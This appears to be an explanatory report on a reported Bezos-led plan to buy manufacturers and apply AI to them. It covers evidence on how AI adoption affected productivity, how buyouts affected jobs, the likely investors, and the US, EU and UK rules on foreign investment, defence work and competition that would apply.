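### When American factories adopted AI

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues found that manufacturers tended to become less productive when they adopted AI, but that the survivors later grew faster than similar firms. They surveyed about 28,500 plants in 2021 and, in a second dataset, followed about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017 and then to 2021. Plant managers reported whether they used AI in six kinds of work, including quality control, maintenance and production scheduling, and which specific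 technologies they used, such as cameras that check parts for defects. The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use.

Total factor productivity is the output a plant gets from a given amount of labour and machinery. In 2021, it was 1.33% lower at plants that scored one standard deviation higher on the index of AI use than at similar plants. A standard deviation measures how far plants typically are from the average. Among the firms followed from 2012 to 2017, the same difference in AI use was associated with a productivity loss of about 2%.

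A third method produced a loss of 44%. Managers at about 12% of plants said a lack of AI expertise had held them back. The researchers assumed that having this expertise leads a plant to use more AI but doesn't otherwise affect how well it runs. Plants without this barrier scored only 0.08 standard deviations higher on the index of AI use, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. The researchers attributed the whole output gap to the difference in AI use, so they multiplied the gap by about twelve to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation. The 44% comes from the same calculation after allowing for machinery. If the assumption is wrong, the resulting error is also multiplied by about twelve. McElheran and colleagues apply the figure only to plants that used AI more heavily because they had the expertise, about 3% of the sample.

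The later gains were small. Between 2017 and 2021, firms one standard deviation higher in AI use added about 0.8% more employees, 0.5% more revenue and 0.3% more revenue per worker than similar firms. Total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5% in that period. The comparison makes AI look better by leaving out firms that closed, yet the 0.3% gain in revenue per worker is still much smaller than the earlier 2% loss, although the two measures differ. The average adopter may not have made up the lost ground by 2021, and the researchers couldn't tell when the gains would outweigh the losses.

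Older firms did worst. The estimates imply that firms younger than about 13 years became more productive between 2012 and 2017, while a 50-year-old firm lost about 4%. AI also displaced useful practices in older plants. Non-managers took part less often in reviews of the plant's performance, and fewer of them knew its production targets. McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of the older plants' losses to dropping practices like these. A foundry that relies on its workers' experience to decide where to put the insulation could lose a lot of productivity in the same way.

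Losses also depended on strategy. Firms with an average interest in new markets lost about 2.4%, while those one standard deviation more interested lost about 1%. Competing on low prices did not reduce the loss. This is encouraging for a buyer who wants a manufacturer to win new orders, though companies that seek new markets may also be better run in other ways.

A holding company might also benefit from owning several factories. Plants that had not adopted AI were estimated to be about 40% more productive per worker if other plants in the same company had. This estimate comes from the same method as the 44% loss, so the exact figure is just as doubtful, but the effect is plausible because one foundry can copy settings that another found by trial and error. Thirty companies with separate managers and computer systems would probably learn less from each other than thirty plants of one company.

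McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, report that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, and that managers' reasons for not using it were mostly cost or the lack of a suitable use. Bezos could pay for the AI, but that would not help plants that have no suitable use for it.

These findings apply better to changing how a foundry pours metal than to designing a valve with Prometheus's tools. The survey covered six kinds of work, none of them product design, and its data predate ChatGPT. Current AI is far more capable and may be easier to install. But "AI isn't plug-and-play," as McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, and firms with a better model would still need to retrain workers, reorganise a production line or build up spare stock in case the new system fails.

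Most buyers could manage an early loss of 2%. If the company in the example purchase added $400 million of value to its materials each year, it would lose about $8 million of its $120 million EBITDA. A bigger loss could be dangerous because the company would still owe interest on $540 million of debt.

### What buyouts did to jobs

The effect of a buyout on jobs has depended heavily on who owned the company before. Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *The (Heterogeneous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts*, studied thousands of American buyouts between 1980 and 2013. They compared each company with companies no fund had bought that were in the same industry and of similar size and age.

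According to the 2019 working paper version, employment over two years, relative to the comparison group, fell by 13% at publicly traded companies that were bought and taken private, and rose by 13% at purchased companies that were already private.

One likely reason is that a family-owned company often lacks the money to expand, and a fund can supply it. A large listed company can usually borrow or sell shares, so its buyer may be looking for offices and plants to close. Funds may also pick private companies that were about to grow anyway, and comparing them with companies of similar size and age can't fully rule that out.

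This evidence suggests that Bezos would be more likely to add jobs at a family foundry than at one of the "industrial giants" that Hoffman mentioned. Employment also fell after funds bought divisions of larger companies, which could be what Bezos meant by "parts of companies". Job growth was weaker at companies bought by funds that had rapidly increased their number of deals, and an investment vehicle that went from no factories to $100 billion worth would be an extreme case of rapid expansion.

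The average change in employment can hide a lot of disruption, because a worker who loses a job at one plant gets little benefit from a new job at the same company's plant in another state. In an earlier study of about 3,200 buyouts, *Private Equity, Jobs, and Productivity* (2014), Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues found a net job loss of only about 1% over two years. But the total number of jobs created and destroyed exceeded the total at similar companies by 14% of employment. Earnings per worker also fell.

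CEPR, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, called the results of the first study troubling for workers and those of the later one "even worse". That is fair for listed companies, but it doesn't fit the growth at private ones.

The 2014 study also found that productivity rose after buyouts, mainly because the new owners closed weak plants sooner and opened stronger ones. They did this without modern AI. So if productivity rose at a manufacturer Bezos had bought, that alone wouldn't show that Prometheus's tools worked. Testing the tools would require comparing plants that used them with plants that didn't, among those that stayed open.

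The acquisition vehicle might also behave differently from these funds. A holding company with little debt and no plan to sell could afford to keep a plant open through a bad year. But if it borrowed heavily and hoped to sell within five years, past results for these funds would be a better guide.

### Bezos's prediction of a labour shortage

Bezos thinks AI will leave employers short of workers. In May 2026 he told CNBC that people who fear AI are "dead wrong", and compared a software engineer who uses it to someone digging a basement who trades a shovel for a bulldozer. He predicted that food and housing would get cheaper, so one earner in many two-income households would stop working. In June he added that some people would give up overtime.

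That argument is about fewer people wanting jobs, but Bezos said at the VivaTech conference in Paris on 17 June that AI will increase the demand for work, according to *‘AI is going to create a labor shortage’* (Gioino, 2026). He said people have "endless" things they want to do, and that AI will remove the barriers that stop them.

AI could lower prices enough for some couples to choose to live on one income, or a household could drop to one income because a machinist lost a job to automation. The first outcome depends on who gets the gains. When David Faber of CNBC asked whether people would share in the rewards, Bezos said they couldn't help but do so, as they had with the plough and penicillin. Those inventions did eventually benefit almost everyone, but eventual benefits are little help to a 55-year-old machinist who needs a wage next month.

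In June, Faber suggested to Bajaj that automation would leave factories without workers. Bajaj agreed that a lot of manufacturing is already automated, but told CNBC that more invention would mean more engineers and more jobs in both engineering and manufacturing. He didn't say how many of those jobs would be on the factory floor.

Some economists are less optimistic. Gioino cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI is eliminating about 16,000 American jobs a month, which would be about 192,000 a year, or one in every 800 in the country. This is too few to prove Bezos wrong about the long run, but it isn't a labour shortage. Gioino also cites a Federal Reserve governor's warning in February that a "jobless boom" was "totally possible", and lists Amazon among the companies that have given AI as a reason for job cuts. But Bezos told CNBC in May that Amazon's layoffs were "not because of AI".

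### What the critics say about the fund

The most prominent critic of the plan to buy manufacturers is Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. On 23 March 2026, four days after The Wall Street Journal's report, Sanders (2026) wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, asking for a public hearing with Bezos. He wanted to know whether displaced workers would get severance pay and keep their health cover. He also called the plan "a declaration of war against the working class" in a social media post, which Common Dreams quoted in an article of the same title.

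Sanders wrote that Bezos's goal was to replace "millions" of factory workers with robots. The Journal had reported that the fund would use AI to speed up automation, which does threaten some jobs, but the passages that Common Dreams and Axios quote mention neither robots nor millions of workers. Axios's sources had said the lab, Prometheus, was working on the steps before production, not on replacing factory workers. Bezos came closest to replying in May, when an interviewer described Prometheus as AI robotics and he answered, "we have nothing to do with robotics". He was talking about the lab and didn't address what the fund might install in its factories.

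The fund would also be too small to replace millions of workers directly. American manufacturers sell roughly $500,000 of goods a year per employee. If the fund spent $100 billion on companies with $100 billion of annual sales, those companies would employ about 200,000 people. If it borrowed enough to spend $250 billion, they would employ about 500,000, or 4% of the country's manufacturing workers. Millions of jobs could be at risk only if other manufacturers adopted the same methods, which they could do whether or not Bezos bought anything.

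Sanders's questions about severance and health cover are still reasonable to ask a buyer, because the buyout research shows that many workers can lose their jobs even when a company's total workforce hardly changes.

Union leaders have mostly talked about AI in general. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, has been pressing for a 32-hour week, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, told Semafor that unions would try to influence state and local laws on AI.

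Fain's proposal and Bezos's prediction both involve people working less, but they differ in who decides how that happens. If AI raised output per hour by 25%, a factory could make the same number of parts in 32 hours a week as it used to make in 40, and keep every worker on the same weekly pay. The owner could instead keep the 40-hour week and dismiss a fifth of the workforce. A union contract could require the shorter week at the same pay, but without one the owner would choose.

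### A hundred times as many designs

In Bezos's example, 10 engineers would do in one year what now takes 100 engineers ten years, which would cut the labour per design to a hundredth. He told Hoffman that the result would be "way more things built". The number of engineering jobs of this kind would hold steady only if companies designed 100 times as many products. If customers wanted only 20 times as many, there would be work for 20 of every 100 engineers.

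On CNBC the same day, Bezos gave a milder example, in which 1,000 people would develop a jet engine in as little as one year instead of ten. Because the team stays the same size, the labour per engine would fall only tenfold, and developing ten times as many engines would keep everyone employed. The 12-hour chip designs that 宇航猿 reports would require more than a hundred times as many designs to do the same.

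There is probably no shortage of ideas. Bezos told CNBC that people never act on 99.9% of their ideas because they are too hard to carry out. If one idea in 1,000 gets built today, building a hundred times as many would still leave 90% unbuilt. Many of those would be bad ideas, or good ones that few people would pay for.

In the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, according to the economist James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015). The number of American factory weavers still quadrupled between 1830 and 1900, because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. That growth took decades, though, and textile employment eventually fell once most people had enough cloth and machines kept improving.

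Cloth got much cheaper because weaving was a large part of its cost. An engineer's time may be a smaller part of the cost of a new product. Economists describe how strongly buyers respond to a lower price with a number called the elasticity of demand, written here as ε:

$$\frac{D_1}{D_0}=\left(\frac{P_0}{P_1}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

*D* is the number of designs companies order and *P* is the cost of developing each one, before (0) and after (1) the new tools. If ε is 1, halving the cost doubles the orders.

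If engineers' pay were the entire cost, cutting labour a hundredfold would cut the cost a hundredfold, and an ε of 1 would keep every engineer employed. But suppose engineers account for $400 million of a $1 billion programme, and the rest goes on prototypes, tests, certification and factory equipment. Cutting the engineers' share to $4 million reduces the total to $604 million, making the programme only 1.66 times cheaper. Orders would rise a hundredfold only if ε were about 9, meaning that a 10% price cut would more than double the number of designs ordered. Very few products have buyers that sensitive to price.

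Faster development would help because a company may start a two-year project that it would never start if it took ten years. It would also have less money tied up before the first sale. And if better simulation replaced some prototypes, the other $600 million would shrink too. Even so, jet engines are a poor candidate for a hundredfold increase. The GE9X needed nine test engines for certification, so 100 new engines tested the same way would need 900. Airlines also don't want 100 kinds of engine, each with its own spare parts and specially trained mechanics.

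Smaller products have more room to grow in variety. A valve maker that now sells 30 standard models could design a separate valve for each of 3,000 orders. Customers would get valves that fit their pipes exactly and waste less energy. But the company would need to make and test all those valves cheaply, and a customer whose valve broke ten years later couldn't buy a standard replacement.

Hoffman makes a broader argument for growth, citing a PwC estimate that most of AI's $15 trillion contribution to the world economy by 2030 will come from people buying more goods, not from higher productivity. She suggests that cheaper experiments will lead to new products as important as the bicycle was in the 1890s. A new industry would need engineers, and the calculation for valves and jet engines leaves them out. This is the best reason to take Bajaj's claim seriously, but nobody can say how many jobs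 a new industry would create or when.

Even if total engineering employment did not fall, the work would change. An engineer who now spends months preparing simulations might spend that time talking to customers, checking the AI's designs and running tests. Someone good at the old job might not get the new one, especially if companies no longer needed junior engineers for the routine work they learn from.

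### Why production jobs could move differently

A factory's number of production workers depends mainly on how many objects it makes, not how many designs it has. A foundry that casts 10,000 copies of one valve needs roughly as much metal and furnace time as one that casts 100 copies each of 100 different valves. The second foundry may need more people, because someone has to change the moulds and settings for each new valve, and a robot that does only one task is harder to justify for small batches.

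If Axios's sources are right about the lab's aims, its tools threaten engineers' jobs more directly than machinists'. This is almost the reverse of what Sanders fears. It is also awkward for Prometheus, because Bezos told CNBC that "the engineer is the customer".

Better designs can still reduce production work. A pump with 12 parts takes less time to assemble than one with 40. Less scrap also means less casting. If a foundry that casts 10,000 blades a year cut its scrap rate from 8% to 5%, it could ship the same 9,200 good blades from about 9,700 castings, so it would need about 3% less work. It could keep all its workers by selling 3% more blades, but if those sales came from another foundry, that foundry's workers would lose the work instead.

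Robots could make a larger difference, even if another company supplied them. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared American regions with more and fewer industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

McElheran and colleagues found that AI also led to more robots and fewer workers at the plants behind their 44% estimate. The estimated job loss of about 43% comes from the same method, which magnifies effects, so its direction is more credible than its size. Even if Bezos is right that Prometheus has nothing to do with robotics, the factories he buys might still end up with more robots and fewer production workers.

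## Who would supply the money and what governments could block

Bezos can buy factories on the reported scale only if investors supply the money and no government stops the purchases. Investors have put billions into Prometheus, but nobody has publicly committed money to the acquisition vehicle.

| Party | Money in the lab | Reported link to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Bezos | Yes, in both rounds | Organiser; his own contribution is unknown |
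| JPMorgan | Yes, Series B | Preliminary talks |
| BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, DST Global, Arch | Yes | None |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) | Not among the named investors | Early talks |
| Other Middle Eastern state funds | None named | Meetings or early talks |
| Investors in Singapore | None named | Bezos travelled there to raise money |

El Cronista's *Jeff Bezos redobla su apuesta en IA*, a Spanish version of the Financial Times's February report, adds that Prometheus, JPMorgan and ADIA declined to comment.

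### What the state funds and asset managers would want

ADIA does not publish its total assets, which outsiders estimate at about $1 trillion. It has reported average returns of roughly 6–7% a year over the past two to three decades, and says it does not seek to run the companies it invests in. That suits Bezos, who would want to run them himself. But the 4.8% annual return in the first case of the worked example would be too low for ADIA, especially on companies that are hard to sell.

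Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi state fund, also tries to build up industries at home, so it might want Bezos's companies to open plants there. It owns most of GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker that supplies the US military, which shows that the US does not automatically block Gulf ownership of sensitive manufacturers. The United Arab Emirates also has a diplomatic reason to invest, because it pledged in March 2025 to put $1.4 trillion into the United States over ten years.

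No report names the investors Bezos met in Singapore. The obvious candidates are the country's two state investors, GIC, which manages much of the government's reserves, and Temasek, which owns large stakes in companies including ST Engineering. ST Engineering repairs aircraft engines and makes defence equipment, so it could be a customer of Prometheus or a competitor of the companies Bezos buys.

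Asset managers mostly invest for pension funds, insurers and other clients, who will want to know when they can get their money back. The managers may also prefer to combine a smaller investment with loans. In 2024 BlackRock, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX started a partnership to build data centres. It aimed to raise $30 billion from investors and reach a total of $100 billion with borrowing.

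### JPMorgan's Strategic Investment Group

JPMorgan's money would come from $10 billion managed by a new unit called the Strategic Investment Group. The $10 billion is part of the bank's Security and Resiliency Initiative, a ten-year plan to arrange or provide $1.5 trillion of finance, about $1 trillion of which the bank had already planned. At the launch in October 2025, the bank said the $10 billion would go mainly to American companies, to help them grow and speed up manufacturing. The focus areas include advanced manufacturing, defence and aerospace, and AI.

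Todd Combs, who runs the group, previously managed investments at Berkshire Hathaway, the company that inspired the vehicle's nickname, "industrial Berkshire". Bezos sits on the initiative's advisory council, which JPMorganChase says will inform its "strategy and investment priorities". Bezos would therefore be asking for money from a programme he advises, and the bank would need to keep him out of the decision on whether to invest. The council also includes the heads of Ford and the defence contractor General Dynamics, either of which might buy parts from a company the vehicle owned.

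In October 2026 JPMorgan reported that the group had committed $5 billion in equity but did not say how much it had paid out, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorganChase Says It Committed $5 Billion in First Year of Security Plan* (2026). If the group's limit stays at $10 billion, JPMorgan could supply at most 5% of a $100 billion vehicle, and only by investing all of the group's remaining $5 billion in it.

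JPMorgan's known investments are much smaller. The bank paid $75 million for 2.7% of Perpetua Resources, which is developing an antimony mine in Idaho, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Jamie Dimon spent years warning about America’s reliance on China*. She also names Hadrian, a start-up that makes aerospace and defence parts in new, highly automated factories. JPMorgan can evidently back AI in manufacturing without Bezos. The group has invested in venture, growth and later-stage companies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *JPMorgan announces US$5B in investments in companies critical to U.S. national security* (2026), whereas Bezos would buy established manufacturers.

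Banking law may also affect the vehicle's structure. The Volcker rule generally stops American banks from putting their own money into private equity funds run by others. A holding company that controls its manufacturers can fall outside that rule, which might help explain why the Financial Times's sources described that structure. But a bank usually still has to sell such an investment within about ten years and can't run the companies day to day.

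### The only fund to reach $100 billion

SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which began investing in 2017, raised about $98.6 billion. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) promised $45 billion and Mubadala $15 billion, so two Gulf states accounted for about 61%. SoftBank committed about $33 billion, and Apple, Qualcomm, Foxconn, Sharp and Larry Ellison's family office supplied most of the rest. If Bezos committed as much as SoftBank, he could raise the money by selling Amazon shares, but $33 billion is far more than he usually sells in a year.

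The outside investors protected themselves by putting about $40 billion of their money into preferred units, which paid 7% a year and ranked ahead of the other investors' claims. If Bezos offered the same terms on 40% of the money in the worked example, the remaining investors' return would fall from 4.8% to about 3.3% a year. Those investors would also be the first to lose money if the AI failed.

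The Vision Fund's results have been mediocre. SoftBank reported a loss of about $18 billion on it in the year to March 2020. Rising share prices later brought the fund back into profit, and by early 2025 SoftBank put its total gain, including gains on shares it had not yet sold, at roughly $20 billion on about $90 billion invested, or about 22%. Most of that money had been invested for more than five years.

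Because the fund was so large, it generally invested at least $100 million at a time, and it spent about $1 billion per company on average. This favoured start-ups that could spend a lot quickly. SoftBank and the fund put more than $10 billion into the office company WeWork, which filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

Katerra, a Californian construction start-up, is a closer parallel to Bezos's plan. It bought architects and contractors, built factories for prefabricated parts and tried to run the whole process with its own software. The Vision Fund led an $865 million investment in Katerra in 2018, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2021. It had expanded into many kinds of building work before it could do any of them cheaply and reliably.

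Bezos would be under similar pressure to spend. Investing $100 billion over five years means spending about $385 million a week. He could buy about eight $50 million foundries every week, or one $20 billion company every year. Buying one large company a year would be much easier to manage, but sellers of large listed companies are likely to get a high price, and buyouts of such companies have tended to cut jobs.

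In July 2019 SoftBank announced a second Vision Fund with a target of $108 billion and listed Apple, Microsoft and Foxconn among the expected investors. Most of the outside money never arrived, and SoftBank supplied nearly all of the capital itself.

### Gulf money in 2026

In March 2026, Axios suggested that Middle Eastern state funds might be more cautious with their money. The war with Iran had begun about three weeks earlier, two days after the Financial Times first reported on the investment vehicle. The war disrupted oil and gas exports through the Strait of Hormuz and left Gulf governments with new defence and repair costs.

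The effect on each fund depends on its government's other sources of money. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can send some of their oil through pipelines that avoid the strait and sell it at higher prices. Kuwait and Qatar have no such route. ADIA can also sell foreign shares to pay for a new investment, as long as Abu Dhabi doesn't need the proceeds.

The Saudi fund's governor said in October 2024 that it would cut the foreign share of its investments from 30% to between 18% and 20%. It therefore looks unlikely to commit another $45 billion to a foreign manager, and Abu Dhabi is a more plausible main backer. Prometheus had reportedly approached some Gulf state funds, but the investors it named in June included none. This is only a weak sign that the funds had become more cautious, because the list may have been incomplete.

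### How the United States screens foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. An investor can have control without a majority of votes if it can veto the budget or the choice of chief executive. CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block it or order the investor to sell.

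CFIUS can also review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can do this if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, or access to nonpublic technical information. Ordinary financial results don't count as technical information.

Most filings are voluntary, but some are compulsory. A fund owned by a foreign state must file before it buys 25% or more of the votes in one of these sensitive companies. An investor may also have to file if the company's technology would need a licence for export to that investor. A short filing takes up to 30 days. A full one normally takes up to 105 days: 45 for a review, 45 for an investigation and 15 for the president to decide. Companies sometimes withdraw and refile to get more time.

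Reviews of Abu Dhabi's investments have also involved its links with China. Mubadala agreed in May 2023 to buy most of Fortress, an American investment firm, and completed the purchase a year later, after CFIUS cleared it. In February 2025 President Trump ordered faster reviews for investors from friendly countries that distance themselves from America's adversaries. The Treasury has since worked on a "Known Investor" programme for frequent filers. The programme could help ADIA, but might make it harder for the vehicle to own Chinese factories.

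### Defence contractors and technical data

A manufacturer that does classified work needs a security clearance for the company as well as for its staff. It must tell the Pentagon's security agency about foreign owners, generally including indirect holdings of 5% or more. The agency then decides whether foreign ownership, control or influence, known as FOCI, puts secrets at risk.

The remedy depends on how much power the investor has over the company. If a foreign investor can't appoint a director, the company's board may only have to pass a resolution barring that investor from classified matters. If a minority investor has a board seat, the company usually needs a security control agreement, under which American directors with clearances supervise the classified work. If the foreign investor controls the company, the Pentagon may require the investor to hand its voting rights to American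 citizens with clearances. Congress has also told the Pentagon to check foreign ownership at companies with unclassified defence contracts above $5 million.

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which could keep military drawings from the lab's engineers in Europe, also apply inside the United States, even to unclassified work. A company usually needs a licence before it shows such data to a foreign engineer in San Francisco, although permanent US residents don't count as foreign. Prometheus could break the law by uploading a fighter engine's drawings to a system that its whole staff can open, even if every investor were American. Since 2024 an exemption has let approved organisations in Britain receive many kinds of military data without individual licences. This might help the lab's London office, but not the one in Zurich.

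### A US aerospace supplier bought with Abu Dhabi money

Suppose the vehicle pays $2 billion for an American company that casts turbine blades for airliners and fighter jets and has a clearance for some classified work. Lenders supply $1 billion, Bezos and other American investors $600 million, and an Abu Dhabi state fund $400 million, or 40% of the equity. The government reviews depend on what the fund receives for its investment.

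| What the Abu Dhabi fund gets | CFIUS | Security clearance | Military technical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the supplier's votes and a board seat | Compulsory filing | Probably a security control agreement | Its director needs a licence to see it |
| A passive share of a fund run by Bezos, with no technical data | Normally no review | Disclosure, perhaps with a board resolution | No access |
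| The same passive share, with access to technical data | CFIUS can review the deal | Disclosure and probably stricter limits | It needs a licence first |

In the first arrangement, the Abu Dhabi fund holds more than 25% of the votes in a company with critical technology, so it must file with CFIUS at least 30 days before the purchase closes. CFIUS might approve the deal if the fund's director stays out of decisions about military parts. If the fund could also veto the budget, CFIUS would probably treat the fund as sharing control. A sale that gave foreign owners control would also require 60 days' notice to the State Department.

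In the second case, the fund is a limited partner, an investor that supplies money but doesn't manage it. An American general partner, controlled by Bezos, chooses the companies and runs them. The Abu Dhabi fund can receive financial accounts and sit on an advisory committee, provided it can't approve purchases, dismiss the general partner on its own or see private technical information. CFIUS normally has no power to review such a stake, even though the fund has supplied the same $400 million. A holding company could get a similar result by issuing shares with no votes.

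In the third arrangement, a small change may bring a passive stake back under CFIUS's jurisdiction, because the fund asks for technical information. It wants the furnace settings so that engineers in Abu Dhabi can learn to cast blades. The fund could instead ask for monthly scrap rates and profits, which would let it judge whether the AI was working without learning how to make a blade.

The passive arrangement is the easiest to approve, but the fund gives up influence and know-how. In return, it might ask for lower fees or a guaranteed payment like the 7% the Vision Fund paid. Mubadala would lose more from these limits than ADIA would, because it is interested in building industries at home.

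### Competition reviews

Merger control, which protects competition, would apply to the purchase even if the buyer were American-owned. In 2026 buyers generally have to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of deals worth more than about $134 million. They must then wait 30 days, and a request for more documents can add many months. The Pentagon advises on mergers between defence suppliers. To stop a deal, the FTC or the Justice Department has to persuade a court that it may substantially reduce competition.

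The $2 billion supplier would need this review, but a $50 million foundry usually would not. A roll-up could therefore buy many small competitors without notifying the agencies. The agencies can still challenge small deals, and under their 2023 merger guidelines, which the Trump administration kept, they can examine a series of purchases together.

In 2023 the FTC sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners and the private equity firm Welsh Carson, alleging that they had bought up anaesthesia practices in Texas and raised prices. A judge dismissed Welsh Carson from the case because it held only a minority stake by then. The firm later settled with the FTC and accepted limits on its board seats and future investments in anaesthesia. Bezos would face less risk of a similar suit if he bought thirty foundries with different specialities than if he bought thirty that cast the same blades.

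Minority stakes face legal limits too. Buying up to 10% of a company's voting shares can be exempt from notification, but only if the buyer is purely passive, which rules out an investor who wants to change how a factory works. American law also generally forbids the same person, or representatives of the same investor, from sitting on the boards of two competing companies.

### Europe and Britain

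Bezos is a domestic buyer in the United States but a foreign one in the European Union. Each EU country decides whether to block a foreign investment on security grounds, though the European Commission and other members can comment. The size of stake that triggers a review varies, and some countries review stakes of 10% in defence companies. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a law requiring every member to screen investments in sensitive industries such as defence and chips, but its main rules won't apply before 2027.

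The European Commission handles competition reviews of large deals itself. One test is whether the companies have combined annual sales above €5 billion worldwide and at least two of them each sell more than €250 million in the EU. A first review takes 25 working days, and a full investigation usually adds at least 90.

Abu Dhabi money could trigger another EU review even if the fund were passive. Since 2023, buyers have had to notify the Commission if the target company has EU sales of at least €500 million and the companies involved have received more than €50 million from non-EU governments over three years. The Commission checks whether state support gives the buyer an unfair advantage, for example by letting it outbid others.

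The European Commission approved the purchase of the German plastics maker Covestro by ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, in November 2025, after ADNOC agreed to remove an unlimited state guarantee and Covestro agreed to share some of its patents. ADNOC was taking over Covestro, so a passive investment by the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) would be less worrying, but Bezos would still have to show the terms of the state money.

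Britain's National Security and Investment Act applies to buyers of any nationality. An investor who acquires more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive areas, including defence, AI and advanced materials, must get government approval first, or the purchase is void. The government has 30 working days for an initial review. It can also examine smaller stakes that give an investor influence. The Competition and Markets Authority separately reviews mergers, including some minority stakes.

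### When one owner has the tools and the factories

The fund would be separate from the lab but would use its technology, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos Raising $100 Billion to Supercharge Manufacturing With AI*. If Bezos controlled both, competition officials would still ask whether he could weaken rival manufacturers by refusing them the lab's tools, charging them more or using their confidential data.

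Suppose a rival foundry pays Prometheus $5 million a year. If Prometheus stops serving it, the rival loses $40 million of orders, half of which go to a foundry the vehicle owns. That foundry makes 30 cents of extra profit per dollar of sales, so it gains $6 million. After subtracting the lost $5 million, Bezos's companies are $1 million better off and have a reason to cut the rival off. This ignores what Prometheus saves by serving one fewer customer. But if the rival can switch to an equally good tool, it loses no orders and Prometheus loses $5 million.

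For now the second outcome is far more likely, because Prometheus has no established product and no market share. Regulators would struggle to block the vehicle's first purchase on these grounds. The concern would grow if Prometheus's tools became essential, but by then the vehicle might already own dozens of manufacturers.

Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm shows how seriously regulators take this problem when competitors already depend on the tool. Arm licenses its designs to many of Nvidia's competitors. The FTC sued in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could withhold Arm's technology from rivals and learn their secrets. European and British officials were also investigating. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months after the FTC sued.

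Regulators sometimes allow such a deal if the buyer accepts conditions. When the defence company Northrop Grumman bought the rocket-motor maker Orbital ATK in 2018, the FTC required it to keep supplying motors to its competitors on fair terms and to protect their confidential information. Bezos could promise similar treatment for outside users of Prometheus's tools, though officials would find it harder to check whether customers had received equally good AI models than whether they had received the same motor.

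Bezos's ownership of Blue Origin could cause problems sooner. If the aerospace supplier in the example also made engine parts for SpaceX, Bezos would control a supplier to Blue Origin's main competitor. He might be able to delay SpaceX's orders or learn about its engines from the part drawings, even if the supplier never used Prometheus's AI.
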